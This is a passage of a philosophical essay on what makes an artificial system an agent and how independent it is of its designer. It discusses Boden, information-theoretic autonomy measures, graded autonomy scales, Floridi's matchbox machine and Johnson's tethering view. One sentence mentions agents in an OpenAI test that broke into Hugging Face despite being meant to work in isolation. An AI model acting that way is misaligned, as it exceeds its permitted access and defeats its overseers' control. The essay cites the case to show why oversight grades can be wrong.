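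This kind of independence is from the designer's specification, and it grows with experience but does not extend to goals. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure that some outside authority imposes, and the later edition says that a designer typically devises it. They warn that a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects could clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Even if the machine learned to do this entirely from experience, it would still be maximising the quantity its designer chose.

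Trained language models fit this scheme awkwardly. The developer trains the model before anyone uses it and typically does not change its parameters during use. If the training counts as the model's own experience, the model relies very little on its designer's knowledge. If it counts as part of the model's construction, everything in the parameters is built in, even though the designer never knew most of it. Russell and Norvig's contrast between the designer's prior knowledge and the agent's own percepts has no obvious place for knowledge that was acquired before deployment but that no designer had.

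The contrast is easier to apply within a single task. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, advanced AI agents can break a complex goal into subgoals and adapt their strategies as circumstances change. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different repair relies on its percepts in a way the wasp does not, even if the improvement lasts only until the session ends.

### Scripts, puppets and the environment

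Nolfi and Floreano objected to calling a robot autonomous merely because it runs unattended. In a passage that Froese and his colleagues quote, they wrote that a robot can hardly be autonomous if its behaviour is "largely dictated by the experimenter". On this view, a robot that follows a programmed route around a laboratory is carrying out decisions its programmer made earlier.

An engineer could answer that "autonomous" was only meant to describe a practical property. The roboticist Tim Smithers, for example, applies it to systems that achieve particular tasks in real environments reliably and robustly. A buyer who needs a machine to inspect a pipeline wants to know whether it will reach the far end, whoever wrote the route. This is a fair defence, but an engineer who makes it can no longer claim that the robot is independent of its designer in anything but operation.

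Designers often set a machine's rules without dictating its behaviour. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant whose path to its nest looks complicated. The ant only reacts in simple ways to each obstacle it meets, so the complexity of the path comes from the ground. A robot that works the same way stores no route, and its designer can't say where it will go without knowing the terrain.

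A third answer, from Nolfi and Floreano's own field, is to leave the rules to an automatic process. Margaret Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) describes simulated insect-like robots whose neural networks evolved over many generations. Each robot began with eyes and whiskers. Where the task did not need the whiskers, evolution could remove the network's links to them and reassign their units to the eyes. Nobody had planned that rewiring. Experimenters still choose the task and decide what counts as doing well at it, so a critic could press the objection by saying that they now dictate the behaviour indirectly. But the word "largely" in the objection allows for degrees, and the evolved robot owes less of its behaviour to the experimenter than the robot with the programmed route does.

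The answer that appeals to Simon's ant also has a problem, because if the terrain determines where the robot goes, the terrain seems to control the robot in place of its designer. Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, identified two conflicting intuitions here. One is that behaviour is less autonomous when the external environment determines it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner relied on this intuition when he argued that the environment, not "autonomous man", controls what people do. The other is that a creature that follows a plan laid down in advance is a mere puppet. Boden associates this second intuition with artificial life and with situated robotics, which builds robots to react to their surroundings without detailed planning. Earlier robots worked out their plans beforehand, mostly in simple and predictable artificial surroundings, and unforeseen details easily stopped them.

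She reconciles the intuitions by denying that autonomy is all or nothing. It depends, in her view, on three aspects of how a creature's behaviour is controlled:

- how far its responses depend on inner mechanisms that its own history has shaped, as opposed to the present state of its surroundings alone;
- how far those mechanisms were self-generated, as opposed to imposed from outside;
- how far the creature can reflect on them or selectively modify them in the light of its wider interests or the problem at hand.

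Both intuitions can then be right. Simon's ant has little autonomy because its surroundings trigger each response directly. The robot with the fixed route has little because someone else supplied its plan. A person who has learned from experience how to find her way, and can decide that today the scenic road is worth the delay, has considerable autonomy in all three respects. A checkers program like those Wiener described falls in between. It worked out its own weights from past games, but it did not choose the factors to be weighted or the aim of winning, and it cannot reconsider either.

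Boden's requirement that mechanisms be self-generated is the one that concerns designers, and it is the hardest to define. Her main example is Boids, a computer model of flocking in which each simulated bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the average velocity of its neighbours, and move towards the centre of the nearby group. These rules produce a flock that divides around an obstacle and rejoins on the far side. Nobody specified this behaviour, but the designer of a flocking model presumably wanted a flock, so emergence of this kind is compatible with a designer getting exactly what she wanted.

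Boden also doesn't provide a way to weigh the three aspects against each other. One can confidently call one system more autonomous than another if it does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. But her account doesn't rank a robot that generated its own mechanisms and can't modify them against one that can modify mechanisms an engineer supplied. She didn't need a ranking, because she was mainly defending human autonomy against the worry that AI explains it away.

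### Measuring autonomy in bits

Fifteen years later, the concept was still unsettled. In *Autonomy: What is it?*, her introduction to a special issue of the journal *BioSystems*, Boden (2008) called autonomy a "buzz-word" and told readers not to expect the contributors' clarifications to be equivalent or even consistent. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, published in the same issue, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) tentatively proposed a way to quantify autonomy.

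Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about which state something is in. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, illustrate entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with a coin. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands the same way up has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain. The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

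Let S be a system's present state, S′ its next state, and E what its environment has been doing. Bertschinger and his co-authors measure autonomy by the mutual information between S and S′ given E:

I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the system's next state when the environment is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the system's present state is also known. The difference is what the system's own state contributes. Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that conditioning on the environment discounts regularities in the system's behaviour that are due to its surroundings. If a lizard is warm at noon and warm a minute later, the sun may account for both.

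Suppose the environment is a lamp that is turned on or off each second by a fair coin toss. A device with two states copies the lamp, so its next state is always the lamp's present state. Knowing the lamp's state leaves no uncertainty about the device's next state, so H(S′|E) = 0. Learning the device's present state can't reduce an uncertainty of zero, so H(S′|S,E) = 0 as well. The score is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

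If we replace the copier with a clockwork device that ignores the lamp and alternates between two states, tick and tock, an observer who knows only the lamp's state cannot predict the device's next state better than chance. Over a long run the device spends half its time in each state, so H(S′|E) = 1. An observer who also knows that the present state is tick knows that the next is tock, so H(S′|S,E) = 0. The score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible for a device with two states.

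Ignoring the environment isn't enough for a high score. If the device tossed a fair coin each second, both terms would equal 1 and the score would be 0, because its present state wouldn't affect the next one. In this respect the measure captures something of self-governance, which randomness lacks. When a system is deterministic, its present state and its environment together fix the next state, so the second term is zero. The score then equals the uncertainty of an observer who sees only the environment, and that observer can be uncertain only if the system carries something over from the past. Bertschinger's 2009 research report for the Max Planck Institute accordingly describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

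The measure tracks independence from the environment and gives no information about independence from the designer. The clockwork gets a perfect score even though its designer decided in advance that tock would follow tick. Russell and Norvig use a similar device, a clock, as their example of an agent whose intelligence belongs to its designer. A trained network that reads handwritten postcodes has independence of specification, but it scores 0, like the copier, if the image counts as its environment and alone determines its answer.

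If the observer also knew the designer's decisions, the clockwork would score 0, because she could work out its state at any later second from knowing when the maker started it at tick. But any deterministic system would also score 0 if she knew its program, starting state and inputs, even a trained network that nobody had programmed by hand. The revised measure would show whether someone with complete information about a system could predict it, but not which part of that information the designer had supplied.

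The measure also has other difficulties, most of which its authors point out. They say it works well if the system can't influence its environment and the two don't interact synergetically. An interaction is synergetic when only the combination of system and environment determines the outcome. A bedside light with a single push button is an example. If someone presses the button or leaves it alone at random, knowing only whether the button is pressed or only whether the light is on doesn't help predict the light's next state, but knowing both is enough to predict it exactly. The formula gives the light a full bit, which seems arbitrary because the result depends just as much on the button.

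Influence on the environment causes a different problem. Suppose a robot writes its state, tick or tock, on a notepad, reads the pad, and then switches to the other state. The robot scores 0 if the pad counts as environment, because the pad is enough to predict the robot's next state, and 1 if the pad counts as part of the robot. When a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and his colleagues recommend leaving the environment out and using the mutual information between the system's successive states, which is 1 bit for the robot. For systems that both affect and are affected by their environment, they define a causal version of the measure, but it requires knowing how the parts interact and does not remove the problem of synergy.

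The notepad matters for AI agents because many of them keep notes in files while they work. Someone has to decide whether such a file is part of the agent or part of its surroundings before calculating the score. The score also depends on where one observes the system, as Albantakis notes of measures calculated from observed activity, so it isn't a fixed property of the system.

### Degrees of autonomy for AI agents

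Recent work on AI agents has mostly returned to the older question of how much a person has to be involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who write for policymakers as well as developers, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. By autonomy they mean the capacity to act without external direction or control. They don't require anything like human mental states. Their scale adapts the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, and it refers to a "principal", usually the person or group that directs the agent:

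- A.0: the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it can do a single task automatically, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take over.
- A.3: it does most tasks independently and needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4: it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with the principal overseeing it outside them.
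- A.5: it does all tasks without oversight or control.

The principal does not have to be the designer. A company that rents an AI agent to sort its invoices is the agent's principal, and it can stop checking the results without changing how the developer trained the model. Moving up the scale therefore increases independence of operation. Taken alone, the scale would put Johnson's landmine near the top, since nobody oversees it.

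The other dimensions partly serve to separate such cases. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it is, so a medical system that administers treatment through connected devices ranks above one that suggests diagnoses to a doctor. Generality runs from mastery of one task to the full range of human cognitive work. Goal complexity rises from a single goal pursued directly to goals that the agent must divide into many subgoals and balance against each other. At the highest level, the agent can also generate its own goal structures without limit and interpret vague objectives. This puts something like independence of goals at the top of a scale of complexity, which is questionable because a simple system could in principle have a simple goal that nobody gave it, and a complicated plan may serve an end that someone else chose.

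Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to four systems, all of which are now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

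AlphaGo learned from professional games and by playing against itself, and it chose its moves without human help. It gets only an intermediate grade for autonomy because people had to start and end the games and deal with technical problems. The grade doesn't depend on how much of its skill its designers specified. This is sensible for regulators, who want to know when someone needs to watch a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at A.1, while A.4 may call for continuous monitoring and a means of overriding the system. They consider full autonomy undesirable because the principal would lose control, unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

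They also stress that giving a model tools, memory or a new setting can change the grades in its profile, even if the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's 2026 estimate of how much of its research Claude "leads" also depends on the setting. It describes how people and a model divide the work at one company, and the same model could have a much smaller role elsewhere.

Grades of this kind can also be wrong when they are based on planned rather than actual oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI test. A grade based on the test's design would have put them lower on the scale than their conduct warranted.

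## Agency relative to a level of description

Whether a thermostat seems to be an agent depends partly on which facts about it one considers. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made this dependence part of their definition of agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They first choose which features of a thing to observe, then ask whether the thing is an agent under that description. An unchanged program can therefore be an agent under one description and not under another. Floridi thinks people keep failing to agree on a definition of agency because they don't state which features they have chosen to observe.

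### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, explain the method with everyday examples such as traffic lights, wine and people's heights. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a variable and list the values it can take. For a traffic light in Rome, the variable might be colour and the values red, amber and green. In Oxford the list needs a fourth value, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle.
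2. Say which feature of the system the variable stands for. This turns the variable into an "observable". If a researcher in Oxford and another in Rome both write h for a person's height, but one means feet and the other metres, they are using different observables.
3. Collect the observables into a finite set with at least one member. This set is a level of abstraction. A wine taster's set might include acidity and colour, and a buyer's might include price and supplier.
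4. State which combinations of values can actually occur. For a height in feet, the rule might be 0 < h < 9. For four working traffic lights at a crossroads, the rule excludes the combination in which all four are green.

The result is a model of the system at that level. Someone who wants more detail can add observables or replace them with finer ones, for example by recording the wavelength of a traffic light instead of its colour. Floridi and Sanders require related levels to be consistent, so whatever is true at the more abstract level must also be true at the more detailed one.

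Leaving out observables can make an orderly system look random. Suppose someone watching a game of chess can see only which column each piece is in, not its row. A rook that moves straight ahead seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen by chance. A second observer who sees only the rows could supply the missing information.

### Three properties of a system that changes

Floridi first considers calling anything an agent if it starts a change or exerts power on something else. A person meets this condition, but so does an earthquake. To exclude earthquakes he and Sanders add three criteria, which they state for a "transition system". This is a set of states together with rules for moving from one state to the next. In the simplest case one can write the rule as a function,

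s′ = f(s, i),

where s is the present state, i is the input from the environment and s′ is the next state. The criteria are then:

- interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other, so inputs affect the system's state and the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- autonomy: the system can change its state without any input prompting it;
- adaptability: interaction can change the rule f itself, as well as the state.

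Their "autonomy" is weaker than most engineers' notions of it. It means independence from present stimulation, so the clockwork device that alternates between tick and tock has it. As Popa points out, it should be distinguished from the ability to pursue goals without human intervention. It also does not depend on who wrote the rule.

An observer has to judge all three properties from the chosen observables. A stone watched from ten metres away for ten seconds does not seem interactive, but over centuries it erodes. Floridi and Sanders also say that a swinging pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive if the description leaves out gravity and air resistance. Including air resistance makes it adaptive, and including its whistling sound makes it interactive. If the pendulum stays autonomous throughout, it then meets all three criteria and is an agent, though Floridi and Sanders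 do not draw this conclusion. Adding gravity to the observables could avoid this result, since the swing would then be a response to an input, but the criteria do not require adding it, so somebody has to decide whether to do so.

### The matchbox machine

Floridi's most detailed example is Menace, the Machine Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, which the British computer scientist Donald Michie devised in the early 1960s. According to Chalkdust's *Menace*, it consists of 304 matchboxes filled with coloured beads.

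Each box stands for a position in which it is the machine's turn to move. Positions that are rotations or reflections of one another share a box. Each colour of bead stands for a square. To make the machine's move, a person finds the box for the current position and draws a bead from it at random, and the colour shows where the machine plays. After a lost game, the person removes the beads that the machine played. After a successful game, as Michie (1963) explains, each box used in the game gets an extra bead of the colour drawn from it. Michie thought that the last moves of a game should have the strongest reinforcement. (Floridi's version has different amounts: a draw doubles the beads and a win quadruples them.)

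Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each possible opening (corner, edge or centre). The chance of an edge opening is 4 in 12, or about 33%. If the machine opens on an edge and loses, three of the remaining eleven beads are edge beads, and the chance falls to about 27%. If it wins instead, under Michie's rule five of thirteen are edge beads, and the chance rises to about 38%. Floridi says that after enough games the machine can no longer draw a losing move.

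Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond to its opponent and choose its own moves, but can't tell whether its way of choosing ever changes. At that level of description, Menace is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

Someone who watches a whole tournament can see that the machine often opens on an edge in early games but rarely does in later ones. Its games have changed the rule it uses to choose a move from a given position. At this level, Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent.

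A third observer watches the tournament and also sees the contents of every box and the written instructions for working the machine, so her description of the machine's state includes the beads. The chance of a move is b/B, where b is the number of beads for that move and B is the total in the box. After each game, b changes according to the instructions. These two rules stay the same from the first game to the last, and only the numbers of beads change. The apparent change of rule was a change of state, so Floridi concludes that Menace is not adaptable and not an agent at this level.

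Floridi treats Menace as representative of machine learning, and the same redescription applies to any system that learns by a fixed procedure. While a neural network is being trained, an observer who sees only its outputs will find that the rule from input to output changes. If she counts the parameters as part of the state, she will find one update formula that applies at every step. AI agents in use differ slightly because their parameters typically stay fixed. An observer who records only the user's latest message and the reply will find that the same message gets different replies as the session goes on. If she records the whole session so far, she will find one rule acting on a growing input.

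Perhaps Floridi shouldn't say that adaptability disappears when the boxes are open. He remarks elsewhere that if a system's transition rules are a visible part of its internal state, adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. The third observer can see Menace's beads, which determine how it chooses and change with play, so by this remark Menace would still be adaptable. Turing's distinction between fixed rules for learning and the temporary rules that they change also suggests this, since in his terms Menace learns whether or not anyone looks in the boxes.

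### The designer is not among the observables

At the tournament level, the observables are the board positions and the results of the games. They do not include Michie or his decisions to build a box for each position and to reward success. An observer at this level can truthfully say that nothing she has recorded shows the machine depending on a designer, but this would be true even if the machine depended completely on Michie.

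A second set of matchboxes could have no instructions for learning. Between games, a hidden expert player would study the results and change the beads as he thought best, so that the machine's play improved as fast as Menace's. (A person moves the beads in Michie's machine too, but only by following the instructions.) At the tournament level nobody could tell the two machines apart, and both would count as agents, although one would owe every improvement to the expert's judgement. Passing the test at this level therefore can't show that a machine is independent of its designer, because the observer assumed its independence when she chose what to record.

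Popa objects that the three criteria do not mention goals. Floridi replies that one could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the observables and that software would pass this test too. It probably would, but an observer who records only that Menace plays to avoid losing cannot tell whether that goal came from Menace or from its designer.

The method allows a description to include the designer. One could add an observable for the source of each change to the beads, with the values "written instructions" and "somebody's judgement". The two machines would then differ, and the difference would be a discovery about them. Michie's machine would turn out to have independence of specification in its playing strength, since nobody chose how many beads each box ended up with. Adding another observable for who wrote the instructions would include Michie in the description of his machine.

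So the dispute is about which level to use. Floridi denies that the choice is arbitrary, because one can rank levels by how informative, coherent, elegant and explanatory the resulting models are and by how well they fit the data. This ranking may not help him, because he and Sanders say that a more detailed level gives a more informative model, and opening the boxes explains everything the tournament observer saw and why it happened. The simpler tournament level is enough for someone who only wants a game of noughts and crosses, but working out who is responsible for a machine's effects requires a level that includes all the candidates. Johnson and Miller similarly object that some levels hide the people involved.

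Floridi also defends a level that hides the code on the grounds that users of modern software usually cannot read it. Users of early software could, he says, so a level that showed the entire program was appropriate for them. This suggests that a company could turn its agent into a non-agent by publishing the code. He would do better to say that a user may choose to ignore the code whether or not she has access to it. But then her lack of access no longer supports choosing that level, and he needs a different reason.

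### Fixed and modifiable tables

Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the method and use it against Floridi and Sanders's conclusion. They ask whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. To answer this, they compare two levels, the user's view and the designer's, and suppose that a table controls the agent's behaviour.

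In the simplest case the agent cannot modify its table, and the designer, unlike the user, can see this. Grodzinsky and her co-authors argue that, at the designer's level, this inability distinguishes the artificial agent from a human one. They conclude that the artificial agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

A matchbox machine whose beads never change would be a machine of this kind. A more elaborate one might follow a table like the one Russell and Norvig imagined for chess, with entries written so that its play improves from game to game. Users would think it was learning and, on Floridi and Sanders's criteria, would be right to call it an agent at their own level of description. Its designer would know that she had written every improvement into the table. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, since they say that learning software no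 longer counts as adaptable once someone reveals its code. They disagree with Grodzinsky and her colleagues about whose view, the user's or the designer's, should decide whether the machine is a moral agent.

Grodzinsky and her colleagues also hold the designer strongly responsible in the harder case, where the agent can modify its whole table. They do so even if the agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions and has versions of learning and intentionality, which Grodzinsky and her colleagues mark with asterisks. In Popa's summary of their reasoning, the designer's intentions continue to constrain the system even when those intentions do not appear at the more abstract level.

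This reason gets weaker as the table changes. If a machine has rewritten every entry, including those that governed how it learned, the designer's intentions may explain very little of what it now does. A better reason is that she decided to build a machine that could rewrite itself and to let other people use it. That is true however little of her original table survives. This reason resembles Johnson's point that the programmer who wrote the worm-planting program engaged in risky behaviour.

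But if this is why the designer is responsible, her responsibility does not show that the machine is not an agent. Someone who trains a dog to attack and then lets it loose is responsible for the bites, even though the dog did the biting. The conclusion about fully modifiable tables therefore means that designers cannot use artificial agency as an excuse, but it leaves open whether the machine acts.

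### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders do not intend their view to provide this excuse. The best defence of it begins with their distinction between accountability and responsibility. A dog can be accountable because it is the source of what it does. To be responsible, an agent also needs the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing and meaning to do it. Floridi's example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both. Oedipus is the source of these evils, but Floridi says we would not hold him responsible for them.

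This allows investigators to say which system caused some harm without first deciding whether it has a mind. Floridi argues that they often need to do this because trying to find one accountable programmer is frequently hopeless. Teams write software from other people's specifications and include components of uncertain origin, and others maintain the product for years. The investigators of the Therac-25 accidents had the same difficulty blaming any single person. People can still deal with the faulty program itself, and Floridi notes that antivirus software already lets users repair, quarantine or delete an infected file.

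He and Sanders also propose a way to judge an agent's conduct from its observables. One defines a "threshold function", which turns the values of the observables into a single value, and people agree in advance on a tolerance. The agent is morally good if the function never exceeds the tolerance. For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly:

100 × (messages sorted wrongly) / (all messages).

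If the tolerance is 1%, a spam filter that gets 8 out of 1,000 messages wrong is good, and one that gets 12 wrong is bad. Calling a spam filter morally bad sounds odd, and "defective" would do as well. But the test can be useful under either name, and applying it doesn't require settling what the filter intends.

The defence succeeds against the charge that Floridi and Sanders blame machines in place of people, because their distinction allows a program to be accountable for a harm while its designer is responsible for it. The defence gives less support to the claim that a program is independent of its designer. People choose the threshold function and the tolerance, and whether a program is the "source" of a harm again depends on the description. Someone who records only what happens on a road on the day of an explosion would name a landmine as the source, while a historian who begins with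 the war would name the soldiers who laid it.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since applied the same strategy to intelligence. In 2023, writing about ChatGPT and similar models, he argued that AI is agency without intelligence, meaning that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. Figà-Talamanca observes in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that Floridi and other defenders of artificial agency grant that AI systems lack features of developed human agents such as intentionality, free will and self-consciousness.

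The thesis lets someone take seriously what an AI agent does to a company's files without claiming that the agent understands anything. It leaves open in what respect the agent is independent of the people behind it. When an agent fixes a bug, it succeeds because the program now runs as the user wanted, so the user sets the standard for success.

Other philosophers think that Floridi's account leaves out something that agency requires. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) compare it with what they call the standard account, which holds that a being is an agent only if its mental states can give rise to its actions. They distinguish action from mere behaviour. A system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients may make decisions with serious moral consequences, but in their view it only processes information and does not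 understand justice or harm, so calling it an agent is a metaphor. They accept that artificial systems play a moral role but deny that this makes them moral agents.

Floridi replies to this kind of objection that nobody has guaranteed access to another's mental states, so we should judge agents by what we can observe. This is a reason to be careful about ascribing intentions, but not much of a reason to think that agency doesn't require them. Doctors cannot observe a patient's pain directly either, but whether the patient is suffering still depends on whether she is in pain. Floridi's reply about freedom is weaker. Like the defenders of machine agency whom Johnson criticised, he appeals to non-determinism. But whether a system looks non-deterministic can depend on the level of description, as it does for the person who sees only the columns of a chessboard.

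Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object, independently of their own account of the mind, that Floridi makes moral agency depend on the chosen level. People who ask whether a machine is a moral agent usually want to know something about the machine, and Floridi can tell them only that it is one at this level and not at that one. He would answer that Turing did the same for thinking when he fixed a particular kind of typed conversation and asked how a machine would do in it. The comparison is fair, but Turing offered his test as a replacement for the question of whether machines think. If Floridi is doing the same, he has replaced the original question about agency without answering it.

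Figà-Talamanca instead takes the criteria to describe internal properties that make a system an agent, whether or not anyone finds it useful to call it one. Popa places the account closer to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system qualifies if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict it. The matchbox example counts against Figà-Talamanca's reading, since Menace gains and loses its status while everything inside the boxes stays the same. But his main argument doesn't depend on that reading.

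Figà-Talamanca compares AI systems to the tentacles of an octopus, which contain about three-fifths of its nervous system. When the octopus fetches an object, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that a tentacle is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptive, but that we should not call it an agent, because its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks AI systems are in a similar position with respect to the people who use them and the organisations around them. He proposes calling them responsive and contested "scaffolds", meaning parts of the environment that agents use for their own purposes. They are responsive because they change their behaviour partly independently of the user, and contested because it can be hard to say who owns the resulting action.

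Floridi could accept the tentacle as an agent at one level of description and the octopus at another. He already counts companies as agents, and their employees are agents too. Something can therefore be part of a larger agent and still be an agent itself. Figà-Talamanca needs to identify a difference between the employee and the tentacle, and an obvious candidate is that the employee has purposes of her own, which she keeps outside work.

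## Computers-in-Society: independent behaviour, dependent meaning

Johnson agrees with Floridi and Sanders that what people find in a computer depends on how they describe it. But she thinks a level of description is irrelevant to whether the computer is a moral agent if it separates what the machine does from the people who design and use it.

Johnson bases this on a distinction between artifacts and technology. An artifact is an object such as a robot or a program. A technology is the artifact combined with the knowledge, practices and relationships through which people make and use it. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) gives the example of a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver telemedicine (care from a doctor somewhere else). Engineers have to test the robot, the hospital has to train the people who run and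 maintain it, and whoever buys it has to check that it fits the hospital's other procedures. Someone who describes only a machine rolling down a corridor leaves all this out. Johnson thinks it is closer to the truth to call the machine abstract and the social arrangements solid, because it takes a mental act to separate the machine from its setting. People tend to think of them the other way round.

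Writers in the Computers-in-Society tradition can therefore grant that the robot has independence of operation and independence of specification. They deny that anyone can properly understand what it is doing without mentioning people, and that it can be responsible for what it does. The second claim does not follow from the first. A judge's ruling makes sense only within a legal system that other people created, but the judge is still responsible for it. So even if a computer's behaviour depends on people for its meaning, Johnson needs another argument to show that the computer is not a moral agent.

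### Why a computer cannot intend

Her argument of 2006 goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act, and an action is an outward event that the agent's mental states cause.
2. One of these states must be an intending to act, which arises from the agent's freedom.
3. Computers have no mental states.
4. Even if some of a computer's internal states counted as mental, none would be an intending that arose from freedom.
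5. Therefore no computer is, or ever can be, a moral agent.

Johnson applies this standard account of action without defending it at length. To show what an intending adds to beliefs and desires, she imagines two men, John and Jack. Both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. Johnson says the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which he did by choosing freely. The shooting can be explained by its causes, such as the movement of the trigger and the bullet, or by John's reasons. She thinks the behaviour of machines can be explained only by its causes.

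She does not show that computers could never have this kind of freedom. She says nobody can tell whether non-determinism in a computer is like human freedom. That is a reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but she concludes that they never can be. She also says that artifacts behave "from necessity" once people have made and deployed them. A compatibilist would answer that people may also behave from necessity and still act freely.

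### How a machine carries its designer's purposes

Johnson says that computers have intentionality, although she denies that they intend anything. In philosophy, intentionality means being about or directed at something. A street map, for example, has intentionality because it is about a town, even though it has no intentions.

For Johnson, a computer gets its intentionality from its function, in roughly the mathematical sense of the word. The designer decides how the system will turn inputs into outputs, in effect choosing a rule f. A user supplies an input x, and the system produces f(x). With a search engine, x is the query and f(x) is the list of results. Between searches the system stays "poised" to respond, but its intentionality is latent until someone uses it. A stick also turns a push into a movement, but no one designed it to. This is why Johnson thinks philosophers were wrong to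 treat machines like natural objects and call both morally neutral.

When a person acts with a computer, the designer, the system and the user all have intentionality. Johnson applies this to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why there is a mine in the field and why a footstep sets it off. She calls such artifacts moral entities, meaning that people can evaluate what an artifact is built to do as well as what its designer and user did. A mine that explodes under any sufficient weight is morally worse than one that disarms itself after a month, even if the same soldiers bury both for the same reason.

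She holds that learning makes no difference to this. The worm-planting program "learns as it was programmed to learn", so in her view it always acts together with its designer and user, never alone. Her argument resembles Samuel's reply to Wiener and has the same limitation, since the designer may never have seen the rule f that the program follows after a month.

### Could the reasons be the computer's own?

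In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computers to people who act for a client, such as lawyers and stockbrokers. A broker pursues her client's interests within the limits of her role, and a program likewise pursues the aims of whoever deployed it. The client can sue a broker who falls below a certain standard of diligence. Johnson and Powers suggest developing such standards for computer agents too, perhaps before putting the agents to use.

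The comparison also raises a difficulty for using tethering as a reason to deny that computers are agents. A broker's trades serve someone else's ends, but she is fully an agent. If a program differs from her, it must be in something other than whose ends it serves. Johnson would say the difference is the broker's mental states.

Thomas Powers later came to think that computers could also have the right kind of states. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, complains that the debate has neglected what must happen inside a computer for it to be a moral agent. He accepts a test much like Johnson's, in which an agent acts for reasons made up of its own intentional states, but thinks a future computer could pass it. He assumes that whatever made human beings moral agents is entirely physical. If so, moral agency does not depend on a soul, and a computer could in principle meet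 all its requirements.

Powers distinguishes external from internal intentional states. A shovel's handle has the external kind, because its shape reflects what the designer knew about the human hand. Internal states belong to the agent and cause its behaviour. Suppose a computer kills a man called Jones. If a power surge caused the killing by flipping some switches, nobody would call it the computer's action. But if the computer represented where Jones was standing and that he was to be killed, and these representations caused the attack, Powers thinks we would be tempted to treat the computer as a moral agent.

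An obvious objection is that the programmer put the representations there, so the reasons are hers. Powers replies that we have no evidence that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it, and that we could not find a person's reasons by looking at a brain scan either. This is a good answer to someone who concludes that a computer has no reasons because they can't find any in its circuits. But it does not show that the computer has any reasons, and Powers admits that his account is partly speculative. Johnson's argument has the opposite fault, since she infers from our ignorance that computers can't be moral agents.

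Powers also argues that internal states do not require consciousness, because a book has intentional content without being conscious. But a book's content is external by his own classification, so the example doesn't show that anything could have reasons of its own without being conscious.

If Powers is right, knowing who made a computer doesn't settle whether it is an agent. But a computer with reasons of its own could still be tethered to the people who made and deployed it, in the same way as any other computer, and they could still be responsible for deploying it.

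### Whether tethering is a description or a recommendation

Johnson and Miller changed the question two years after Johnson's article. They ask how people should conceptualise computer systems that behave independently, and treat the answer as something people have yet to settle. They borrow the idea of "interpretive flexibility" from the sociology of technology. When a technology is new, different groups disagree about what it is and what it is for, and the disagreement usually ends when one interpretation wins. A standard example is the Victorian bicycle. Early machines with one very high wheel were dangerous, and many people thought them unsuitable for women. Partly because of these concerns, manufacturers developed a different kind of bicycle.

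Johnson and Miller think that artificial agents are still at this stage, so people can decide what to make of them. They recommend against the term "artificial moral agent" because it draws attention away from the people who create and use the system. Johnson had already warned that this encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic, beyond people's control. Someone who believes this has little reason to demand a better design.

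Tethering therefore combines a description, that people make computer systems, deploy them and give them their purposes, with a recommendation to talk about the systems in a way that acknowledges these people. Hardly anyone in this debate denies the description, and one can accept it and still call a system an agent. For example, "The agent deleted the records, and the company had given it permission to" mentions both the agent and the company.

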